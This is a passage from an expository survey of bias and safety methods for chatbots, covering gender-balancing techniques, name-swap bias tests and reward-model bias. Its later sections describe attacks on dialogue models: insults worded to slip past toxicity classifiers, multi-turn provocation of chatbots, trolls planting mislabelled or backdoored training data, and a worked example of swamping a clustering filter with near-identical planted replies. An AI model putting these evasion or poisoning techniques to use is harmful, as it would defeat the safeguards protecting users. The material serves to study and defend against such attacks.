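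The penalty removed all the gender gaps, probably because the model could no longer distinguish "he" from "she" and gave both versions the same reply. Liu and colleagues warn that this may make replies less diverse. It would also cause problems in any conversation about someone's mother and father. Under both methods, the chatbot almost stopped mentioning family or careers, so its replies became more equal partly because it said less about either.

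Augmentation keeps each insult aimed at a woman and adds a copy aimed at a man, and more than a third of the replies remained offensive. A developer should therefore remove or replace the insults before augmenting the data.

Automatic swaps also produce bad sentences. "Her" can correspond to "him" or "his", so a simple program may turn "I saw her" into "I saw his". "She is expecting twins" becomes "He is expecting twins", which is grammatical but usually false. Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Queens are Powerful too* that the word lists are also incomplete, since theirs lacked "hag" and "wench", both common in the fantasy dialogues they studied.

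### Collecting the missing dialogues

Those dialogues came from LIGHT, a text adventure game for which crowdworkers invented characters and then played them. Male words made up 73.4% of all gendered words in LIGHT, compared with 69.8% on Reddit and 50.1% in ConvAI2. LIGHT also had 258 male characters and 159 female ones, and the character descriptions mentioned men nearly three times as often as women.

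Three annotators checked each description for offensive content, and the researchers removed the roughly 2% that any of them flagged. No one flagged the descriptions of a woman who spends her days washing clothes and cleaning, or of a wife who is "loyal and loving" to a farmer. Each is plausible for a medieval villager, but the data is biased because so many of the women in it are described this way.

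To add more female characters, Dinan and colleagues paid workers to rewrite existing descriptions by hand with the gender reversed, which avoids the errors of automatic swaps. Other workers invented new characters after reading examples such as a woman who sets out on ambitious adventures. Even with instructions to avoid stereotypes, they created three times as many men as women, and the researchers discarded all the male characters. Pairs of workers then acted out 507 new dialogues, about 6% of the original data's size, with instructions to assume that men and women are equal in the fictional world.

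The new characters brought the totals close to balance, at 646 female and 608 male. But training on the extra dialogues alone reduced the chatbot's bias less than combining them with augmentation and control labels. A 6% supplement can't outweigh the rest of the corpus. The workers also created too few women in their first attempts, which suggests that a larger collection would need constant checking.

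### Control labels

The third method leaves the replies alone and tells the model what kind each one is. Dinan and colleagues sorted the replies into four groups by whether they contained a female word (F) and a male word (M), and added the group's label to the context. If $b(r)$ is the label of reply $r$, the training loss becomes

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta\big(r_i \mid c_i, b(r_i)\big)$$

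When people use the chatbot, the developer sets the label to the neutral group, whose replies contain no gendered words. About 61% of the replies in LIGHT's test set belong to that group, 27% have only male words, 8% have only female words and 5% have both.

The unmodified chatbot exaggerated the gender imbalance in its training data. Even when the human reply contained only female words, it used male ones nearly 78% of the time. In one reply, it introduced itself as both "abigail" and the king. The chatbot trained with all three methods followed the labels much more closely. A classifier flagged 10.4% of its replies as offensive, compared with 14.3% for the unmodified chatbot and 13.0% for the human replies.

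Human judges found it harder to guess the speaker's gender when this chatbot used the neutral label, and they found it just as engaging. The researchers asked judges to guess gender because that worked better than asking about bias directly. But this question measures only how gendered the language is, so a chatbot could do well on it and still treat women worse.

Xu and colleagues added the same labels when fine-tuning BlenderBot. The first three columns of figures below describe replies to Reddit contexts, and perplexity was measured on polite crowdsourced chat.

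| Label in use | With male words | With female words | Flagged | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | 10.4% | 2.7% | 10.0% | 8.8 |
| Neutral | 4.4% | 1.5% | 5.3% | 9.7 |
| Female words only | 2.7% | 39.7% | 9.8% | 9.9 |
| Male words only | 36.8% | 2.0% | 8.6% | 9.9 |
| Both | 29.2% | 27.6% | 9.6% | 10.3 |

The neutral label cut the number of gendered words by more than half and the number of flagged replies by nearly half. Perplexity rose by a tenth, which is unsurprising because the label is wrong whenever the human reply contains a word like "she". When asked which chatbot they would rather talk to, crowdworkers split 50–50 between this one and the ordinary one.

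The neutral label made gendered words rarer but did not balance male and female words. Male words had appeared in about four times as many replies as female words, and they still appeared in about three times as many afterwards. On ConvAI2 contexts, ordinary BlenderBot used male words in 4.3% of replies and female words in 4.1%. With the label, the figures were 0.8% and 1.6%, so female words became twice as common as male ones.

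The neutral label also gave no protection against hostile users. In the 180 hostile test dialogues, judges accepted 55.6% of the replies with the label and 55.0% without it, a difference of one reply. Xu and colleagues say this is arguably the wrong test for a method that addresses gender bias. They still recommend using the labels because doing so doesn't make the chatbot less engaging, but add that a full evaluation would need other measures.

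### Group bias in current assistants

ChatGPT can remember a user's name, and Eloundou and colleagues used this to compare its answers to women and men. They gave six OpenAI models real users' requests, each once with a typically female name and once with a typically male name. GPT-4o then judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would represent a harmful stereotype.

Some pairs will match a stereotype by chance. If a chatbot ignored the name and gave each reading half the time, 25% of pairs would match the stereotype and 25% would reverse it. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract the reverse rate from the forward rate. In the ECE example, a random pair has education for the woman and engineering for the man with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, and the reverse with a probability of 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. The difference is 20 percentage points, the same as the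 gap in the first table.

They also had to hide from GPT-4o which group received which answer. When GPT-4o had this information, it labeled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the groups.

On random requests, the net rate was below 0.1% for every model. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was above 2% on requests to write a story, while the other models stayed below 1% on all 66 kinds of task. Four models had rates roughly 3 to 12 times higher before reinforcement learning, so much of the bias remained after fine-tuning on example conversations and fell during reinforcement learning.

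GPT-4o's judgments agreed well with people's on gender (a correlation of 0.86) but less well on race. Agreement was lowest for comparisons of Hispanic and white names (0.34). OpenAI still lists an evaluation of this kind in its system card for GPT-5.6, a 2026 model.

Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that swapping names can't reveal differences caused by how people write or what they ask about. Word lists also miss cues in a speaker's voice. *VIBE* (2026) found that audio models' answers to open-ended requests shifted with the speaker's gender and accent.

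Reinforcement learning can also introduce bias through the reward model. Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on prompts in African American English, and all 17 gave higher scores to replies in mainstream English than to the same replies in the dialect. A program had translated the texts, so unnatural wording may have lowered some scores. On texts that people had written in both varieties, some models gave the dialect higher scores.

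A developer can't assume that a better reward model will be fairer, or rely on one test to find out. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) compares five strong reward models and finds no common direction in their gender bias. The model with the least biased results on the WinoGender test had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on StereoSet.

Preference data can target gender bias. For *GenderAlign* (2024), GPT-3.5 wrote conversations on gender-related topics with neutral, objective answers, and the researchers paired each answer with a worse one to the same question. They found 99.7% of the preferred answers free of gender bias, but only 50.4% of the rejected ones biased. When the rejected answer isn't biased, the model learns from whatever else separates the two answers. Such data can teach a chatbot to avoid openly biased answers, but judging each pair on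 its own can't reveal that education came up too often for women across many replies.

### Neutral wording and equal treatment

Liu and colleagues object to measuring bias by counting gendered words, because this treats reasonable differences between men and women as bias. For example, a reply about someone's pregnant sister should say "she". The count also misses bias in replies that contain no gendered words. None of the 2,000 replies about ECE needs a gendered word, so all of them could be labelled neutral, and a chatbot trained with that label would still steer women towards education.

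Finding that gap takes paired contexts and a measure suited to the subject. Once developers have found it, they could close it by labeling each reply "education" or "engineering" instead and having the program choose between the two labels at random, regardless of who is asking. It would be better still for the program to ask the user which meaning they intended.

A chatbot's replies can be equal on average and still be bad. One that insults women and men at the same rate meets Liu and colleagues' definition of fairness for offensiveness. Giving women and men identical answers can also be wrong, for instance when a symptom has different likely causes in each.

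Equal treatment of dialect speakers could mean answering everyone in standard English or answering each person in their own variety, and it isn't obvious which is right. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. They argue that the people who speak a dialect should have a say in how a chatbot uses it.

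## Robustness to hostile users and planted data

Most tests so far have not included anyone trying to defeat the method. A hostile person can word an insult so that the detector misses it, provoke the finished chatbot into saying something offensive, or plant bad dialogues in the training corpus. A defence that works against one of these attacks may do nothing against the others.

### Insults worded to get past a detector

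People who want to insult someone on a moderated forum soon learn which words the filter catches. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, used the same behaviour to train a better detector:

1. Train a classifier on Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity.
2. Ask crowdworkers for messages that the classifier passes, but that nobody should send "in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online".
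3. Retrain the classifier with these messages added.
4. Repeat with new messages, which must now fool both the original classifier and the latest one.

Workers wrote 1,000 offensive messages in each of three rounds, trying to beat a classifier. For comparison, workers with no classifier to beat wrote another 3,000 offensive messages. Nine safe messages were added for every offensive one. The table shows F1 for the offensive class.

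| Training data | Wikipedia comments | Ordinary offensive messages | Messages written to fool a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia only | 83.3 | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| Wikipedia and ordinary messages | 82.1 | 88.0 | 41.8 |
| Wikipedia and adversarial messages | 78.0 | 83.7 | 67.6 |

The original classifier scored zero on the last test set because the set included only messages it had passed. The share of attempts that got through is a fairer measure. In the third round, the original classifier passed 83% of the workers' messages, while the version retrained on the first two rounds passed 19%.

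The final score of 67.6 is probably too high, because workers wrote the test messages to fool earlier versions of the classifier and could not try any on the final version. On messages from the third round alone, the final version's F1 was 59.9.

The workers changed how they wrote as the classifier improved. Profanity appeared in 18.2% of the ordinary offensive messages, but in 2.6% of the adversarial ones in the first round and 1.2% in the third. The word "not" rose from 2.8% of ordinary messages to 9.8% of adversarial ones in the third round. In hand-checked samples, the adversarial messages also relied more often on figurative language (19% against 11%) and on knowledge of the world (14% against 8%).

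A word list does little to catch such messages or to prevent a chatbot's own offensive replies. Xu and colleagues blocked BlenderBot from using listed words, but the share of its replies to Reddit contexts that were flagged fell only from 10.0% to 9.1% with one list and 7.9% with another, because the chatbot could still be offensive using permitted words.

Adversarial training also made the detector more likely to flag harmless text. On Wikipedia comments, its precision fell from 85% to 71%, so the share of flags that were wrong nearly doubled. A developer who deletes every flagged reply would lose more good data.

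The classifier was easier to fool when workers had to continue an existing conversation. Their average score for fooling it, out of five, had dropped from 4.56 in the first round to 1.6 in the third, but rose to 2.89 in this setting. For example, after one speaker mentioned working at a gas station, a worker replied that the speaker needed to follow their dream of not working in one. The classifier read only the reply, so it could not recognise the insult.

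Dinan and colleagues then trained classifiers on these conversations. Adding the context raised F1 from 56.8 to 60.5, or from 59.0 to 66.4 when the input also marked where the context ended and the reply began. For a simpler model that averages word vectors, adding the context lowered F1 from 37.1 to 23.6. Context therefore helps only if the detector can distinguish one speaker's words from another's, which Detoxify also failed to do on DiaSafety.

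### Provoking the trained chatbot

Xu and colleagues collected the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD) dataset to study attacks on the chatbot itself. Crowdworkers talked to a chatbot, tried to get offensive replies from it, and marked each reply as safe or unsafe. Three other people then checked the labels. The dataset has 5,784 dialogues and 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages are offensive, and chatbots produced a third of those.

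The chatbots gave an offensive reply to about a third of the offensive messages and to 12.9% of the harmless ones. A filter that checks only what the user says would therefore miss many of the messages that provoke offensive replies. Workers also got better at provoking unsafe replies with practice. Each further message in a conversation raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 15%, so a test that uses single messages will underestimate the problem.

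Adding BAD to the training data raised a safety classifier's F1 on adversarial dialogue from 60.7 to 80.8 and lowered it by at most two points on the older test sets. A version that read only the latest message still reached 78.3, so most of the gain came from the adversarial examples rather than the context. However, the test dialogues come from the same collection as the training dialogues, which makes them easier for this classifier. It did poorly on DiaSafety, a dataset that other researchers built differently.

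Researchers still use both datasets. The organisers of a 2025 competition on evaluating chatbots gave them to participants as development data, according to *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025).

Xu and colleagues also had each chatbot write the next reply in 180 hostile dialogues that they had kept out of training, and asked three people to judge each reply. The last column of the table shows how many replies the judges thought more than half the population would consider unsafe.

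| Chatbot | Acceptable | Unsafe to most people |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Reddit only | 57.2% | 15.0% |
| BlenderBot | 55.0% | 12.2% |
| Baked-in safety, trained from scratch | 68.3% | 11.1% |
| Baked-in safety, fine-tuned | 75.6% | 7.8% |
| Baked-in safety, fine-tuned, imputed labels | 78.3% | 9.4% |
| BlenderBot with the 2019 classifier | 78.2% | 8.4% |
| BlenderBot with an ordinary classifier | 87.2% | 3.3% |
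| BlenderBot with the BAD classifier | 94.4% | 0.6% |
| BlenderBot with the BAD and sensitive-topic classifiers | 96.6% | 0.6% |

Training on replaced replies prevented about half of BlenderBot's unacceptable replies, while checking its messages with the BAD classifier prevented seven in eight. The BAD classifier also interfered less with friendly users than the ordinary classifier did, making the chatbot change the subject in 0.3% of its replies to them, compared with 2.6%. Adding the sensitive-topic classifier to the BAD classifier raised that rate to 4.8% and prevented only four more unacceptable replies in the hostile test.

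The 94.4% figure has two limitations. The hostile dialogues came from conversations with six chatbots, and the one with the BAD classifier was not among them. Nobody had looked for its particular weaknesses, as a determined user would. A hostile user can also keep trying. If 5.6% of replies are unacceptable and a conversation contains seven replies, the chance of at least one bad reply is

$$1 - 0.944^7 = 0.33$$

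This assumes that every message is as provocative as those in the test and that failures are independent. Even so, a chatbot that passes on 94% of messages could fail in a third of such conversations.

### Why clean data helps less here

Training on polite conversations roughly halved BlenderBot's flagged replies in Reddit contexts and reduced them even more in polite contexts. But in the hostile dialogues, judges accepted slightly fewer replies from BlenderBot than from the model trained only on Reddit.

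A label used to make a smaller chatbot write in a calm style had a similar effect. It lowered the share of flagged replies to Reddit contexts from 16.1% to 3.8%, but in the hostile test, judges accepted 60.0% of replies with the label and 62.2% without it.

An average over ordinary contexts can hide this weakness. If $p(c)$ is how often context $c$ occurs and $u(c)$ is the chance of an unsafe reply to it, the measured rate is

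$$U = \sum_c p(c)\,u(c)$$

Suppose 98% of contexts are friendly and lead to an unsafe reply 0.5% of the time, while 2% are hostile and lead to one 45% of the time. The overall rate is 1.4%. If cleaning the data lowers the rate in friendly contexts to 0.1%, the overall rate falls to 1.0%, even though a user who sends only hostile messages still gets an unsafe reply 45% of the time.

Cleaning lowers $u(c)$ for hostile contexts only if the cleaned data contains good replies to similar contexts, and deleting flagged examples removes many such contexts. Xu and colleagues didn't run the hostile test on a chatbot trained after deleting flagged replies, but they did run it on DialoGPT, whose developers had removed offensive forums from its training data. Judges accepted 52.8% of DialoGPT's replies, and 61.7% when it had to write longer ones.

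Baked-in safety keeps hostile contexts in the training data and replaces the replies to them, but only where the classifier recognises the hostility. A politely worded question meant to draw out a prejudiced answer may not trigger it. If the reply also passes, the example stays unchanged and the chatbot does not learn to avoid the question. A classifier that runs while people use the chatbot can still catch the answer, because it checks the chatbot's own reply. This probably explains much of why the ordinary classifier achieved 87.2% in use, but only 75.6% when it was used to choose which training replies to replace.

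The model trained from scratch may also have learned to change the subject when a text resembled Reddit, whether or not anyone was being hostile. It changed the subject on 97.2% of Reddit contexts but on only 0.4% of polite crowdsourced ones. The hostile dialogues were also chats between a crowdworker and a partner, so they may have resembled the polite crowdsourced contexts more than the Reddit ones.

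### Contributors who plant bad examples

If a developer trains a chatbot on public conversations or user feedback, anyone who takes part can influence what the next version learns. Hostile users may exploit this by deliberately adding harmful training examples, which is called data poisoning. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes attacks that give examples the wrong labels from backdoors, which leave a model's behaviour normal until a particular pattern appears in its input. Developers can look for suspicious examples before training, limit their effect during training, or test and repair the model afterwards.

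In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied helpful users and "trolls", who deliberately mislead. They simulated a group of users, half of them trolls. Each user contributed about ten messages and labelled them safe or unsafe. They then trained a safety classifier on 200 of these messages and tested it on correctly labelled ones.

To find suspicious labels, they divided the training data into parts. For each part, they trained a model on the others and checked whether it agreed with the users' labels. They then tried removing single examples, removing every message from users with too many disagreements, and doing both. Another method scored each example $x$ by combining the two kinds of evidence:

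$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\,\bar{f}(\text{the user's other examples})$$

Here $f(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the user's label, $\bar{f}$ is the average of those probabilities over the user's other labels, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, a doubtful label with an $f(x)$ of 0.6 scores 0.75 if $\bar{f}$ is 0.9, but only 0.4 if $\bar{f}$ is 0.2. The developer removes examples with low scores.

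The table gives the classifier's error rate, with safe and unsafe messages weighted equally, so random guessing would give 50%. In the first column of figures, trolls reversed 80% of their labels. In the last column, they contributed only subtly offensive messages and labelled them all safe.

| Method | Reversed labels | Everything labelled safe | Subtle offence labelled safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 31% | 21% | 21% |
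| Remove suspicious examples | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 23% | 20% | 38% |
| Remove both | 12% | 10% | 28% |
| Combined score | 15% | 17% | 30% |
| Remove every wrong label (ideal) | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Removing both suspicious users and suspicious examples worked best against reversed labels. Removing only users did worse than removing only examples, since even trolls got some labels right. These results support combining the two kinds of filter, which Xu and colleagues suggested but did not test. When there were no trolls, using both filters raised the error only slightly, from 4% to 5%.

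In the table's last column, no method improved on ordinary training, and every removal method made the classifier worse. Ju and colleagues suggest this is partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of subtle offence, so the models that checked the labels could not learn from it that such messages were unsafe. When the models checked examples individually, only 29% of the labels they flagged were wrong, and they found only 12% of the wrong labels. Removing the flagged examples therefore mostly removed honest users' work.

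Unfortunately, that column is the closest to an ordinary dialogue corpus, because nobody labels the replies in a forum thread and standard training treats every one as a good example. The logs from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the public in 2022, have the same problem. Crowdworkers judged 31% of the users' messages in a sample to be of poor quality, and 42% of those, or about 13% of the sample, were rude or inappropriate.

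Ju and colleagues had crowdworkers label 527 messages from 81 logged conversations, then scored the messages with an existing safety classifier. Considering the average score of each user's other messages identified bad messages better than scoring each message alone. The classifier had been trained on separate data, so the users in these conversations could not have corrupted it. A developer who trains on user contributions should likewise keep a trusted, separately labelled dataset for the detector. Users can still easily avoid a check of their history by opening a new account for every contribution.

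Content filters can also miss planted dialogues that look harmless. An, Yang and colleagues (2026) found this when they tested several guard models in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*. Their defence works on individual tokens during fine-tuning, so it doesn't depend on accepting or rejecting whole examples. Halloran and Bhatt rewrote every reply before training, which doesn't require finding the bad ones either, but attacks using planted data still succeeded nearly a third of the time in their best result.

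### Clustering methods under attack

Liang and colleagues criticise pipelines built on trained classifiers for adapting poorly to adversarial attacks. When people find new ways to be offensive, the developer has to collect new labels. TEMP and ISAAC need no labels, so a developer could rerun them on newer conversations. That would be an advantage, but neither paper tests the methods against an attacker who adapts to them.

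The researchers planted the insults in the booking data themselves, and the DiaSafety contexts and original replies existed before TEMP. No one in either test changed their approach after seeing the method's output.

An attacker who did adapt could exploit the majority assumption that the largest groups of similar replies are safe. ISAAC compares each example with its 150 nearest neighbours. Suppose the largest safe cluster normally holds 30% of the replies to some kind of message. If 35 of the 150 neighbours are planted and nearly identical, the safe cluster holds about 34 of the remaining 115, so the planted replies become the largest cluster. The number of planted replies needed doesn't grow with the corpus, so a low overall rate of offensive replies offers little protection.

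Planted replies could also do more harm with ISAAC than with a pipeline. If a pipeline's classifier misses 35 planted replies, the chatbot trains on 35 bad examples. ISAAC with winner-take-all sampling would copy the planted reply to every example whose neighbours it dominates, including examples that already had good replies. Counting each contributor only once in a group and removing near-duplicates would make this harder. Neither paper includes these steps, and both steps would remove some of the repetition that the method relies on.

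### Multi-turn tests of newer assistants

Modern assistants have far more safety training than BlenderBot, but their responses can still become less safe over long conversations. *SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 4,053 dialogues of three to ten turns in English and Chinese. One of its six categories is aggression, which includes threats, insults and contempt. Human annotators wrote the users' messages, adapting them as the conversation went on, while GPT-4 and two Chinese models played the assistant.

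Two language models then scored each tested model's replies from 1 to 10 for recognising the risk, handling it safely and staying consistent under pressure. Each dialogue's overall score was its lowest, since a single bad reply can undo several good ones. One of the judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo, agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time.

| Model | Recognises aggression | Handles it safely | Stays consistent |
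|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B-Chat | 6.93 | 7.87 | 6.98 |
| MoonShot-v1 | 6.89 | 7.62 | 7.32 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 6.81 | 7.51 | 7.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.96 | 7.57 | 7.29 |
| o3-mini | 6.66 | 7.28 | 7.12 |
| Baichuan2-7B-Chat | 6.75 | 7.65 | 6.82 |

Of the 18 models in the main results table, 16 were worst at recognising risks in the aggression category. The gaps were often only a few tenths of a point, but the pattern is consistent enough to suggest that insults and threats in conversation were harder to recognise than, for example, requests for illegal help.

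These averages do not reliably indicate how often attacks succeed. Baichuan2-7B-Chat scored close to the other models on aggression but had the highest attack success rate across the benchmark, at 69.6%. Stronger reasoning did not guarantee safety. Cao and colleagues single out o3-mini, a reasoning model, as vulnerable, while Yi-34B-Chat was among the safest.

The newest models tested, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, date from early 2025, so the scores don't measure how well the assistants of late 2026 resist hostile users. The conversation history was also fixed in advance, so a model that would have refused at the second turn still had to continue from another assistant's answer, and the user couldn't adapt to the tested model's replies.

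Developers now also generate hostile conversations for training. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) describes a method for models that process images as well as text. One model plays the hostile user and rewrites each planned message to fit the conversation so far, while a stronger model writes the replies. If $s_t$ and $h_t$ are the safety and helpfulness scores of the reply at turn $t$, a dialogue with $T$ turns enters the training data only if

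$$\min_t s_t \geq \tau_{\text{safe}} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{T}\sum_t h_t \geq \tau_{\text{help}}$$

The chatbot then learns from the replies with the usual likelihood loss. This data contains many hostile contexts paired with good answers, unlike a corpus cleaned by deletion.

The strict safety rule keeps bad replies out, but it also removes long dialogues more often than short ones. If each reply has a 95% chance of passing, 86% of three-turn dialogues survive but only 60% of ten-turn ones. BAD's crowdworkers had the most success in longer dialogues, so the training data could contain too few of the hardest cases. A developer could instead rewrite only the reply that failed and keep the rest of the dialogue.
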